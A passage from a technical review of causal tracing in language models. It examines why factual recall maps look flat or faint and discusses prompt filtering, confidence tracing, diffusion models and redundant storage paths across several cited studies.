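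Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% directly. With reasoning, the failures fell to 11% or 12%. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts these models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and far fewer of those they hadn't encoded. The facts don't require several steps of inference, so Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps the model recall facts it has already stored.

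The recall failures are probably less common with causal tracing prompts, which normally give the subject and ask for the object. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked for the object and 74% when asked for the subject. Under the stricter test, a model doesn't "know" a fact if it answers both questions that ask for the object but fails on the reverse ones.

Smaller models often failed to encode facts in the first place. In the Gemma3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion, is close to the bottom of that range, and most of the other models traced so far have fewer than 15 billion. Calderon and colleagues didn't trace any model, but it seems reasonable to infer that missing knowledge is a likelier cause of flat maps in these models than in a frontier model, where the first explanation to consider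 would be a failure of recall.

How far this inference applies depends on the facts. Calderon and colleagues chose answers that were hard to guess and avoided those in a page's opening sentences, so their facts are probably harder than the location of the Space Needle. Tracing only the prompts a model answers correctly also excludes most facts it doesn't know, so the inference matters most for prompts that nobody has checked.

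To give an idea of how common such prompts could be, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, ran a version of the sampling test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 21,036 facts about entities ranging from popular to obscure. The model never gave the right answer for 14,373 of them (68%), sometimes gave it for 3,931 (19%) and always gave it for 2,732 (13%). The share of unknown facts is nearly twice the 36% that Gekhman and colleagues found for PaLM 2-S, probably because both the questions and the models differed. Pletenev and colleagues also found that Llama knew most of the answers in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, very well.

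If recall is the problem, one could trace the fact in a context where recall succeeds, such as the passage from the encoding test. A clear peak there would show that the model has stored the fact but did not recall it from the original prompt. However, the passages are about 100 words long and contain other clues, which noise on the subject's name would leave intact. A flat map could therefore mean that the model used those clues instead of the name.

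### One fact in several tasks

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* treats a fact as either stored in the model or not, and then examines whether the model can retrieve it when asked. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) question this view in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*. They tested facts in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements, at 105 points in the training of OLMo-3-7B. If the model used one store for all formats, a fact it could retrieve in one format should soon be retrievable in any other format it had learned to handle.

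In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable combinations of fact and format, the fact had not appeared by the expected point. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.3%. Facts that a model could pick out from given options were especially slow to carry over to other formats. Excluding true-or-false statements, only 3% to 42% of them appeared on time, compared with 40% to 90% of facts that the model could already produce unaided.

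These failures don't necessarily mean that the facts are stored separately. Elhelo and colleagues counted a model as able to handle a format if it retrieved at least a quarter of the facts in that format. Many of the failures could therefore come from poor skill at the format. The threshold for counting a fact as retrieved made little difference for the smaller model, but the strictest threshold lowered the larger model's failures to 33.5%.

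Their second experiment tests storage more directly. In other models, they searched for small sets of attention heads and MLP neurons that supported one fact in one format. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, switching off such a set lowered accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, and on other formats or other facts by at most 8%. The search selected for this specificity, but Elhelo and colleagues measured the drops in accuracy on wordings the search had not used. They left out plain sentence completion, the format causal tracing normally uses, because it didn't suit these chat-trained models.

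The two studies therefore differ on why a model can complete a passage but can't answer a question about it. Calderon and colleagues would call this a failure to recall a stored fact. On Elhelo and colleagues' account, the model may have stored the fact in a way that lets it complete the passage but not answer questions. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between two phrasings of the same question, but rewording a question doesn't change the task the way switching to multiple choice does.

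On both accounts, knowledge shown in one format is weak evidence of what a model can retrieve in another, so experimenters should test whether the model knows a fact in the same format they will trace. The inference about small models also needs qualification, because a flat map for a completion prompt may mean that the model can't retrieve the fact for that task but can still use it in another.

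Recognising a fact is particularly weak evidence that a model can produce it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts to models from four families and tested them after every pass through the training data. In every family, the models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could give the answer. For a while they recognised facts well above chance but produced almost none. During that period, a true-or-false test would suggest that the model knows the fact, even though it would give the correct token little probability on a completion prompt, leaving little to trace.

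### How often the model saw the fact

When a model's training data is public, researchers can estimate what the model knows without prompting it. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted the OLMo-7B training documents that contained both the subject and the object of each of 1,197 facts in 12 languages. Across all 12 languages, the logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled the fact.

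That figure almost certainly describes groups of facts with similar counts, because the model gets a single fact either right or wrong, and such results couldn't follow a straight line so closely. Predicting recall of individual facts was harder. For English, the best rule was to expect correct recall for facts found in at least 108 documents, and it was right 82% of the time. But the model's accuracy in English was already about 80% early in training and barely rose afterwards, so always expecting correct recall would have done almost as well.

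The rule was 82% accurate on 1,197 facts, so it made about 215 mistakes. Only seven of these were facts below the threshold that the model recalled anyway. The other 200 or so were facts at or above the threshold of 108 documents that the model got wrong. The model may have stored some of these facts even though the prompt failed to bring them out. For others, the documents may have mentioned the subject and object together without stating the fact.

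At least for these English facts, a low count is therefore stronger evidence that the model doesn't know a fact than a high count is that it does. In other languages, low counts are also less reliable, because the model sometimes recalled a rare fact that it had probably learned from English text.

Liu and colleagues checked the model's complete answer, because "Antwerp" and "Antananarivo" start with the same token. Yu and colleagues checked only the first token, so some wrong answers of this kind would count as correct.

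### Tracing the model's confidence

When the correct token's probability is too low to trace, one can trace another quantity, such as an estimate of the model's confidence. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced both in *SCIURus*. They asked the model each question 32 times and trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's last-layer state at the end of the question, how often it answered correctly. They used the classifier's output as the confidence estimate. For the corrupted run, they replaced the subject's embeddings with zeros instead of adding noise.

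Teplica and colleagues used causal tracing and experiments that switched off whole layers to test whether the same parts of a model produce both its answer and its confidence. If they do, each restoration should recover the same share of both. In their example about the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi, a former prime minister of Malaysia, nearly the same states restored the answer and the confidence. For "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the state at "Google" raised the confidence but lowered the probability of the correct answer, also "Google", below its level in the corrupted run. This was common when the question contained the answer. From results across eight models and five datasets, they concluded that the answer and the confidence mostly depend on the same parts of the model.

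Some of this agreement follows from the design. The classifier takes as input the same final state that determines the model's next token, so fully repairing that state must restore both the confidence and the answer. Partial restorations are a better test because they could recover one without the other, as the Google example shows.

Teplica and colleagues excluded questions that the model answered wrongly with high confidence, such as one about which instrument Terence Blanchard plays, because the correct answer's clean probability was too low for them to meaningfully select the components that contribute to it. A confidence trace would still be possible for these questions, and might show which states made the model confident in its wrong answer. When the model doesn't know a fact and isn't confident in any answer, there is little confidence to trace, so that map would probably be faint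 as well.

The clean values distinguish these two cases without any restoration. The estimate would first need to be checked on the facts in question. Teplica and colleagues trained the classifier for this experiment on TriviaQA but applied it to different facts, and they note that such classifiers often generalise poorly to new data.

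## How are prompts filtered before tracing, and what do the filters miss?

Most studies discard facts the model doesn't know before tracing. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, give the usual reason. Causal tracing measures how far a restored state recovers the correct prediction, so the result means little unless the model makes that prediction in the clean run. Their method, which is unrelated to the PrISM collections, updates facts that change over time, such as who is mayor of Toronto. They ran LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on 22,708 such facts, with a date in each prompt, and kept the 533 it answered correctly.

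That is 2.3% of the collection. Other studies use different filtering rules, and the rule affects which flat maps can appear and what they could mean.

### The rules in use

| Study and model | Rule for keeping a prompt | Number kept | What it secures | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, GPT-2 XL | The model continues a template and names the correct object before any other capitalised word | 1,000, sampled at random (a later audit covers 1,209) | The correct object is the top prediction | Low clean probabilities, words that give the answer away |
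| Meng and colleagues, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX | The same prompts, minus those where the larger model predicts a different object | Not stated | The larger model also answers correctly | The same giveaway words, written by another model |
| Zhang and Nanda, GPT-2 XL | Two prompts have equally many tokens but different answers | 145 pairs | Wording alone cannot produce both answers | Answers suggested by a name |
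| Saynova and colleagues, exact recall in GPT-2 XL | The answer is correct and stable, the subject has over 1,000 page views, and no filter finds a surface cue | 1,322 prompts (191 facts) | Few guesses or obvious shortcuts | Cues the filters don't cover |
| *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Qwen3 and Mixtral | Both candidate answers are single tokens, the correct one leads by at least 1.0 logit, and noise cuts the lead by at least 0.5 | Qwen3: 256 of 390 tried; Mixtral: 256 of 581 | Noise has a measurable effect | Correct answers that are not the top prediction |
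| Huang and colleagues, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | The model answers a dated prompt correctly | 533 of 22,708 (the main text says 500) | The model gives the correct answer | Guesses, answers that ignore the date |

Zhang and Nanda's pairing rule supplies a contrast answer and also tests whether the model uses the name in the prompt. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the name, so a model that ignored it would favour the same answer in both. That answer is right for one prompt and wrong for the other, so the logit differences would cancel and average zero. The average in GPT-2 XL was 6.85, so the model was clearly using the names. It may still have guessed from how they sound, because the rule allows an Italian-sounding name to be paired with a Japanese-sounding one.

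A model can also answer a dated prompt correctly without using the date. John Tory was mayor of Toronto until February 2023, and Olivia Chow took office that July. A model that answers "John Tory" whatever the date will be right whenever the prompt gives a date in his term. Huang and colleagues added noise to the subject and to the date in separate experiments. If the model ignores the date, adding noise to it would have little effect, and the map for the date would be flat. Their average map for the date does show strong effects at the prompt's last token, so the date must have mattered for many of the 533 facts, but the filter doesn't guarantee that it mattered for all of them.

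### When the model writes part of the prompt

Meng and colleagues started from templates in CounterFact, their collection of facts, and had GPT-2 XL continue the text by always choosing the most likely token. If the model produced the correct object before any other capitalised word, they cut the text just before the object and used the result as the prompt. This avoids one problem with ambiguous prompts. Any "the" or "downtown" that the model generated before the object is already in the prompt, so it no longer competes with the answer.

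The words the model writes can reveal the answer. Saynova and colleagues found prompts of the form "[X] professionally plays the sport of ice", where the answer is "hockey". After "ice", the obvious next word is "hockey", whoever the athlete is. Adding noise to the athlete's name leaves "ice" intact, and it removed less than 40% of the answer's probability. They don't report a causal tracing map, but it would probably be flat or very faint.

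A confident, correct answer can therefore give a flat map even if the model knows the fact. If the model used what it knew about the athlete, it probably did so one token earlier, when predicting "ice" rather than "basketball" or "football". Tracing "ice" after "plays the sport of" would test recall better. The same applies to "[X]'s expertise is in the field of quantum", where the answer is "physics".

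In eight of the prompts, the model's own continuation reversed the meaning. One reads "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of", and the recorded answer is "medicine". The selection rule accepted it because GPT-2 XL predicted the expected object, even though the completed sentence negates the fact. A peak in the map for such a prompt might show that the model associates the subject with medicine, but it couldn't show that the model was recalling a true statement.

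The test for capitalised words can also reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. As described, it would reject "The Space Needle is in the Pacific Northwest city of Seattle", because "Pacific" comes before "Seattle". It would accept "plays the sport of football and hockey" for someone who plays only hockey, because "football" has no capital letter. Both examples are invented, and nobody seems to have counted such cases.

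For GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, Meng and colleagues reused the prompts that GPT-2 XL had generated. This keeps the wording constant across models, but the larger models might have continued the templates differently, so some of the prompts may be less natural for them.

### An audit of 1,209 prompts

Saynova and colleagues audited 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They describe this set as the basis of the 2022 result, although the original paper reports a random sample of 1,000. They had only one wording for each fact, so they couldn't test for guesses, but they could look for surface cues and check how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Their counts can be combined as follows:

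| Page views of the subject | Surface cue found | No cue found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or fewer | 172 | 193 | 365 |
| More than 1,000 | 338 | 478 | 816 |
| Total | 510 | 671 | 1,181 |

The remaining 28 prompts are missing from the page-view counts. Of the 510 prompts with a cue, 335 had one only in the wording, 155 had one only in the name, and 20 had both.

The 478 prompts with a popular subject and no detected cue are the most likely cases of exact recall. They make up about 40% of the set, but this is only a rough estimate of how many facts GPT-2 XL recalled, because some of the 478 may be guesses and some of the other 731 may be recalled facts.

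The total effects suggest that the model often used more than the wording. The 22 prompts with a negative total effect and the 37 that lost less than 40% of their probability make 59 in which the name mattered little, whereas 355 had a cue in the wording. For at least 296 of those 355, noise on the name therefore removed 40% or more of the answer's probability. (Noise can also lower a probability by disrupting the model in general, so the name may have mattered less than this suggests.)

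The prompt filter's top-ten rule probably causes the mismatch, since the tenth most likely token may have a probability of only 1%. One of the flagged prompts is "MacApp, a product created by", with the answer "Apple". Apple is a reasonable guess for an unnamed product, but the name "MacApp" must make it much more likely. Comparing the answer's probability with and without the name would separate this prompt from "plays the sport of ice" better than a yes-or-no flag does.

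### Which flat maps does each filter remove?

The **top-1 correctness** filter keeps a prompt only if the model's most likely next token is the right answer. This avoids tracing answers the model would not have given, such as "Berlin" for Sonar Kollektiv. It doesn't remove lucky guesses, which are more common when there are fewer possible answers. Suppose a model knows 20 facts out of 100 and guesses the rest. If one guess in ten is right, 8 of its 28 correct answers are guesses. If half the guesses are right, as in a balanced true-or-false task, 40 of its 60 correct answers are guesses.

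In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) used a true-or-false task of this kind, asking GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL whether statements such as "Sunglasses block sun" were plausible. The models did poorly at first, and the models' causal tracing maps showed no pattern. After fine-tuning on the task, the maps had clear peaks at the subject, verb and object. Gupta and colleagues had expected weak effects from a model that answers almost at random, because noise can hardly make it worse. This result supports choosing tasks the model can do, rather than only filtering for the individual answers it gets right. But fine-tuning also changes the model, so the new peaks don't prove that the original model had the same knowledge in the same place.

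A **minimum clean probability** removes maps that look flat because the answer had little probability to lose, including those from many ambiguous prompts. It doesn't screen out giveaway prompts, which tend to have high clean probabilities. Raising the threshold could increase their share of the sample, because a prompt where "ice" gives away "hockey" will pass, while one where the model recalls the fact but gives the answer a low probability will fail.

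*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing* instead requires a margin of at least 1.0 logit between the correct answer and one particular wrong answer, which makes the correct answer at least 2.7 times as likely. A prompt would pass if the correct answer had a probability of 0.3% and the wrong answer 0.1%, even though the model would almost certainly output something else.

The same study's single-token rule avoids fragments such as "Bed", which Saynova and colleagues counted as a correct start for "Bedford" in Llama 2. But the rule may favour short, common answers such as languages and countries. Facts about native language and citizenship, which can often be guessed from a person's name, make up 29 of the 256 facts kept for Qwen3 and 42 of the 256 kept for Mixtral.

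**A minimum total effect** removes no-effect maps, whether they come from weak noise, a low clean probability or a prompt that gives the answer away. It does not remove late-only maps, scattered maps or guesses that depend on the name. An absolute minimum of 10 percentage points, for example, would also exclude every fact with a clean probability below 10%. Requiring the noise to remove a given share of the clean probability instead would keep unlikely answers in the sample.

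Using the same noise to select facts and to measure effects biases the results. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing* used one draw of noise per fact for both, which favours facts whose draw happened to be unusually damaging. Suppose noise cuts the lead of some facts by 0.5 logits on average, and the draws are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. Half the draws then meet a threshold of 0.5 logits, and those draws cut the lead by 0.9 on average. Restoration therefore starts from an unusually low point and has more to recover. Measuring with a second draw would avoid this bias.

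Requiring **agreement across paraphrases** removes guesses that change with the wording. These guesses tend to produce late-only maps. The filter doesn't remove shortcuts that give the same answer across wordings, such as those about invented subjects. It also needs several wordings of each fact. CounterFact includes two paraphrases per fact, so a limited version would be possible there.

Filtering by **subject popularity** removes many facts that the model probably never learned. In the audited set, a threshold of 1,000 page views would remove 365 prompts. It would do much less to remove surface cues, which the filters found in 47% of the prompts about little-viewed subjects and 41% of those about popular ones. The threshold also ignores differences between models, so it would remove many facts about little-viewed subjects that a large model has probably memorised.

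**Removing surface cues** eliminates prompts that the model can answer without the name, which are the most likely source of no-effect maps with a high clean probability. It also eliminates prompts whose answer the model can guess from the name. But the name filter flagged 175 of the 205 audited prompts it could check, or 85%. (The paper gives 92.5%, which doesn't match its own counts.) Most people have names that are common in their country, so a strict filter leaves mainly people with untypical names. Facts about them are good evidence of recall when the model gets them right, but they aren't representative of what the model knows about people.

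None of these filters removes a fact because it is stored across many components. But requiring a minimum clean probability could still exclude such facts if that kind of storage makes a model less confident, and the filtered sample would then understate how common it is.

### What filtering costs

A map averaged over filtered facts can describe how a model recalls the facts that passed, but not how often tracing fails to find a clear recall site, because the filter has removed many of the likely failures. Huang and colleagues rejected 97.7% of their initial facts before tracing. Their collection covers changes that took effect between 2023 and 2025, and LLaMA-3 dates from 2024, so the model can't have learned some of the new answers. It may have stored others but failed to retrieve them from the prompts used. The single total for rejected facts doesn't separate these two cases.

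Comparing models raises a further problem because they complete different facts correctly. Meng and colleagues traced GPT-J and GPT-NeoX only on facts that GPT-2 XL had also completed correctly. This makes the samples more alike, but it leaves out facts that only the larger models can complete, which probably include the harder ones. Their finding that the maps look similar across models therefore applies mainly to facts that the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL had learned.

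The alternative is to select facts separately for each model, as *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing* does, but then the two samples differ in content. For example, Mixtral's has 26 facts about native languages, while Qwen3's has 16. This matters because the effects vary a lot by relation. Restoring the chosen expert in Qwen3 raised the logit difference by an average of 1.39 for facts about where people worked, but only 0.02 for facts about genre, though these averages cover just five and seven facts, respectively. The paper sensibly treats its results for the two models as separate case studies instead of a controlled comparison.

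It also repeated the analysis with looser thresholds, requiring a lead of 0.5 and a drop of 0.25. This gave 512 facts per model, and the main pattern held for both models. This is reassuring, but any fact that passes the strict thresholds also passes the loose ones, so the new sample may contain many facts of the same kind. The sample also still excludes facts on which noise has almost no effect, which are the most relevant to flat maps.

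When a study doesn't report its filter, readers can't tell whether its results differ from another study's because of the model or because of the sample of facts. Suppose a model answers 1,000 facts correctly. For 300 of them, the clean probability is 70% and the peak indirect effect is 25 points. For the other 700, the figures are 10% and 2 points. A researcher who traces all 1,000 will report an average peak of 8.9 points. Another who also requires a clean probability of at least 50% will report 25 points for the same model.

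Published averages differ even more than this. Huang and colleagues report a peak of 54.9 points for MLP restorations in LLaMA-3, against 6.6 points in the 2022 study of GPT-2 XL. The models, prompts and settings all differ, so the filter is only one possible reason for the gap. But LLaMA-3's restored answers must have averaged a probability of at least 54.9%, which is twice the mean clean probability in GPT-2 XL. Much of the gap could therefore come from more confident answers, so it does not show that LLaMA-3 stores facts eight times as locally.

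### What a study should report

A study should state its full selection rule, including how it chose the traced token, where it cut the prompt and whether it used the same noise for selection and measurement. It should also give the number of facts tried and the number dropped at each step, in order. Among the studies compared here, *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing* comes closest, giving its thresholds, the number of facts tried and the most common relations in each sample. But it combines all its tests into a single yield, so a reader can't tell whether Mixtral lost more facts because of its tokeniser or because its answers were less certain. Its yields are also estimates for the full collection of 21,919, because the search went through a shuffled list and stopped once it had 256 facts, within the first few hundred records.

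The mean clean probability and mean total effect don't show how much individual prompts differ. In GPT-2 XL, the mean clean probability of 27% could come from 1,000 prompts that are all near 27%, or from 250 at 90% and 750 at 6%. In the second case, three-quarters of the individual maps would be very faint before normalisation. A histogram would distinguish these cases. A plot of total effect against clean probability would be better still, because it would also show giveaway prompts, where the clean probability is high and noise barely lowers it.

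It would also help to trace a random sample of the rejected prompts and publish those maps separately, with the reason for each rejection. If prompts that failed only the probability threshold had a clear early site when measured in log-odds, the filter would have been removing recalled facts, but if they had only a late site, they would look more like guesses. Researchers would learn more from either result about why recall signals are absent than from another average over facts chosen because they trace well.

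## Do facts that a model answers confidently also give weak or scattered maps?

Weak prompts, open-ended prompts and missing facts can each produce a map with no clear early site, but they don't seem to explain every flat map. When Park and Jo compared models on equally probable answers, the differences between sharp and faint maps hardly shrank. However, the faint maps came from masked diffusion models, which don't have to generate text from left to right. The two left-to-right models in the comparison had strong early sites on average, even for facts they answered without much confidence.

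### Comparing models at equal confidence

A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blank tokens, called masks, and fills them in over several steps. Each position can use information from every other position, including later ones, whereas left-to-right models can use only earlier ones. Park and Jo paired LLaMA-3-8B with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model of similar size trained from scratch, and Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-7B, a diffusion model whose training began from Qwen2.5's weights. To trace the diffusion models, they added eight masks after the prompt and tracked the probability of the correct answer at the first mask.

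LLaDA's maps were fainter than Qwen's even though its mean clean probability was higher (0.54 against 0.49), so confidence was unlikely to fully explain the difference. To check, Park and Jo sorted each model's correctly answered facts into bands by clean probability and measured the early-site peak of the average normalised effect in each band. The table gives these peaks as percentages, with the number of facts in brackets.

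| Clean probability | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2 | 71 (36) | 21 (53) | 84 (53) | 34 (109) |
| 0.2–0.3 | 45 (32) | 18 (59) | 65 (124) | 28 (89) |
| 0.3–0.4 | 71 (62) | 16 (52) | 76 (93) | 34 (76) |
| 0.4–0.5 | 78 (73) | 14 (66) | 77 (100) | 35 (66) |
| 0.5–0.6 | 76 (77) | 19 (62) | 66 (89) | 41 (79) |
| 0.6–0.7 | 59 (76) | 23 (71) | 74 (82) | 45 (55) |
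| 0.7–0.8 | 68 (76) | 20 (57) | 74 (49) | 46 (52) |
| 0.8–0.9 | 66 (120) | 38 (72) | 85 (50) | 49 (58) |
| 0.9–1.0 | 86 (283) | 49 (56) | 93 (36) | 67 (37) |

In both pairs, the diffusion model had the lower peak in every probability band. LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% as high as LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen's. Even for facts to which LLaDA gave a probability near 1, its peak (49%) was lower than LLaMA's peak (71%) for facts to which LLaMA gave a probability of only 0.1 to 0.2.

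Little of the gap comes from differences in confidence. Weighted by the number of facts, the confidence bands average 74% for LLaMA and 24% for LLaDA, a gap of 50 points. If LLaMA's facts had been spread over the bands as LLaDA's were, its average would have been 69%, so its greater confidence accounts for only 5 or 6 of those 50 points. For Qwen and Dream, the same adjustment widens the gap from 35 points to 37.

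Within the two left-to-right models, the peak shows no steady rise with confidence below 0.9. LLaMA's is 71% in the lowest band and 66% in the band from 0.8 to 0.9. (Park and Jo attribute its dip to 45% to the small number of facts in that band.)

### What equal confidence leaves open

Park and Jo traced each model on the facts it answered correctly, so the same band of clean probability may contain different facts for LLaMA and LLaDA, with different proportions of recall, shortcuts and guesses. The facts came from the set of 1,209 prompts in which Saynova and colleagues found hundreds of surface cues. If, to use invented figures, recalled facts had a peak of 70% and all other answers had a peak of 10%, the average peak would be 64% in a band with 90% recalled facts and 28% in a band with 30%.

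This explanation accounts for the whole result only if the diffusion models have far fewer recalled facts in every band, including the one near certainty. That seems unlikely, particularly for Dream, which started with what Qwen2.5 had stored, although further training could have overwritten some of it. Tracing only the facts that both models in a pair answer correctly would help settle this.

The noise may also have damaged the diffusion models more. Two facts with the same clean probability can have very different corrupted probabilities, and normalising doesn't fully correct for this. In the band from 0.4 to 0.5, the peaks were 78% for LLaMA and 14% for LLaDA. If each average came from one fact with a clean probability of 0.45, and noise reduced both answers to 2%, restoration recovered 89% of the lost log-odds in LLaMA and 39% in LLaDA. That gap is smaller than the one in probability,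 but still large. If noise instead reduced LLaDA's answer to 0.02%, the same 14% peak would mean that restoration recovered 70% of the lost log-odds. Park and Jo's tables for the matched comparison list clean probabilities but not corrupted ones, so it is hard to tell which case is closer to the truth.

An average can also have a low peak when individual facts peak sharply but at different sites. Park and Jo found that the average peaked at the same site for their least, middle and most confident facts, but individual facts within each group could still peak at different sites.

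Even if each fact's map really is fainter, the reason could be how information moves through the model rather than where the weights store it. In a left-to-right model, only the last token of "Space Needle" has access to the whole name. In a diffusion model, the state at "Space" can also draw on "Needle" and form its own representation of the landmark. Restoring the state at "Needle" then leaves the state at "Space" damaged, and that state can still affect the answer. In DiffuGPT-m, a much smaller diffusion model that Park and Jo also traced, the strongest effect was at the subject's first token, which fits this explanation. Restoring all the subject's tokens together, one layer at a time, would test it.

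Park and Jo repeated the localisation in LLaDA and Dream with two other methods, one based on gradients and one that switches off ten MLP layers at a time. Both ranked the layers at the subject's last token in nearly the same order as causal tracing, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. This supports the location of the early site but not its faintness, because a strong peak and a weak one can give the same ranking. Editing also worked nearly as well at the faint site. Changing MLP weights at the early site replaced single-token answers in 92% of cases for LLaDA, compared with 98% for LLaMA, and in 97% for Dream, compared with 100% for Qwen.

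### Redundant and jointly necessary stores

"Diffuse storage" covers several arrangements, and causal tracing gives a different result for each. Suppose two components, A and B, both store information about the Space Needle. The clean probability of "Seattle" is 50%, and adding noise to the name disables both components and reduces it to 1.8%. The table shows the probability of "Seattle" under three invented arrangements. A and B are interchangeable, so restoring either one alone gives the same result.

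| How the answer depends on A and B | Restore A | Restore A and B | Switch off A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Their contributions to the log-odds add up | 12% | 50% | 12% |
| Both are necessary | 1.8% | 50% | 1.8% |

If restoring either of two components is enough to recover the answer, the map has two full peaks, so redundancy can't explain a flat map. Redundancy would mislead an experimenter who switched components off one at a time, because removing either one changes nothing. If both components are necessary, restoring only one has no effect, even when the model answers confidently.

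With many contributors, the additive case starts to look like the jointly necessary one. If ten layers each add 0.4 to the log-odds, restoring one of them raises "Seattle" from 1.8% to 2.7%, while restoring all ten brings it back to 50%. The 2022 results were roughly like this. Restoring a single MLP layer had a negligible effect, but restoring a window of ten did not. Meng and colleagues proposed that the outputs of the middle MLP layers accumulate. The standard account has therefore always included some spread over neighbouring layers, and under it, restoring one MLP layer at a time should produce a flat map.

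A ten-layer window covers 21% of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers but 36% of Qwen2.5-7B's 28, so it locates a fact less precisely in Qwen2.5-7B. Wider windows also tend to recover more because they restore more of the clean run. And because a window covers neighbouring layers at a single token, it can miss a fact whose recall depends on two distant layers or two different words. Repeating a trace with several widths would at least show whether an effect appears only when enough layers are restored together.

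A map of hidden states is less affected by spread across layers, because each state includes the sum of what the layers up to that point have added. If layers 5, 12 and 20 each supplied part of a fact at "Needle", restoring the state after layer 20 would restore all three parts. This would recover the full answer only if the model's processing of later words used information from that state alone, and none from the damaged states at earlier layers.

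### Minimal and backup paths

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) measured how many layers have to process a name before the model can answer. They used 2,000 prompts each for LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, all with single-token answers that the model predicted correctly.

One paper uses the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", whose answer is "German". It locks the name by copying the name's states at one layer into all later layers, so that no later layer can change them. When the name was locked too early, the model answered with a word such as "The". In the paper's illustration, layer 9 was the earliest layer at which the name could be locked and the model still answered "German", so no later layer had to process the name further.

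They then looked for earlier layers that the model could skip. To test a path, they passed Merkel's states only through chosen layers and filled the skipped layers with states from a second prompt, about Bill Gates, whose answer is "English". A jump from the input straight to layer 5 produced "English", so it had skipped at least one necessary layer. A jump to layer 4 produced "German", and from there the model could jump to layer 8. They call the result a minimal path because removing any of its layers would lose the answer. To find a backup path, they repeated the search but allowed it to end at a later layer.

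| | LLaMA, primary path | LLaMA, backup path | Qwen, primary path | Qwen, backup path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean last layer | 4.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| Mean length, counting the input embedding | 5.9 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Mean skip size | 0.7 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Answer lost if only the path's final state remains | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.1% | 76.9% |

The word "non-contiguous" in the title describes Qwen's paths better than LLaMA's. 78.6% of Qwen's primary paths skipped at least one layer, compared with only 33.1% of LLaMA's. The figures for the primary paths are exactly consistent if "skip size" means the total number of layers skipped along a path. In that case, LLaMA skipped less than one layer on average, and its usual path was an unbroken run of layers from the bottom of the model.

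A path through several layers may include layers that don't store the fact. Some may only combine "Angela" and "Merkel" into a representation of one person, or convert a retrieved property into a form that the model can use. Hochman and colleagues allow for such roles, but still conclude that the model stores each fact across many layers. Each step also works on the result of the last, so a map of hidden states can have a strong peak even when the path is long.

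Their results suggest that most of these prompts would have an early site. When they replaced the name's states after the end of the primary path with another name's, LLaMA stopped giving the right answer on 99.5% of prompts and Qwen on 99.4%. Evidently the model still had to move the answer, or something leading to it, from the name to the later words.

The last row of the table gives better evidence of spread. Hochman and colleagues supplied the path's final state to all later layers and replaced everything before it with states from the other prompt. About half of the correct answers on the primary path disappeared, so in those cases the final state was not enough. Some information must have moved from the name to other tokens at earlier layers, and restoring a single state would miss it.

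However, this test is harsher than causal tracing. States from the Gates prompt push the model towards "English", whereas noise mostly obscures the name. The test also counts only the top answer, so a restoration that raised "German" from 5% to 40% would fail if "English" stayed ahead, even though the same rise would make a bright cell on a map. The failure rates of 44.5% and 56.1% therefore don't estimate how often a map would be flat.

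In a related experiment, 50.1% of LLaMA's primary paths and 63.8% of Qwen's needed at least one layer to pass information to later words. Hochman and colleagues had not expected about 15% of all paths to need this as early as layer 0, before the model should have retrieved anything. Some of these answers may depend on how the name is spelled, since a name alone is often enough to guess someone's native language. The prompts only had to have correct answers, so they probably included such shortcuts, and some may have had low clean probabilities.

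LLaMA had a separate backup path for 80.1% of its prompts, and Qwen had one for 82.7%. For about a third of prompts, the model could also switch from the primary path to the backup partway through, which suggests that layers are partly interchangeable. Backup paths add redundancy, which should make an answer easier to restore, so they can't explain a flat map.

It is also unclear whether the models use these paths in ordinary operation. Hochman and colleagues say the paths may be remnants of training. Where a backup path ends depends partly on the method. When the skipped layers received a locked copy of Merkel's own states instead of states from the Gates prompt, the average endpoint of LLaMA's backup paths moved from layer 13.9 to layer 17.7, while the primary paths hardly changed.

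### Peaks in unexpected places

Some correctly answered facts give maps that aren't flat but still don't follow the usual pattern. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, reported that "many" factual traces in GPT-2 XL don't show the usual division, in which MLPs matter at the early site and attention matters at the late site. Their evidence for "many" is thin. They give one example from the 2022 paper, in which MLPs matter at both sites, and an average with a weak but visible MLP effect at the late site. Correct guesses in the sample could have produced that late effect in the average, since guesses depend on late MLPs.

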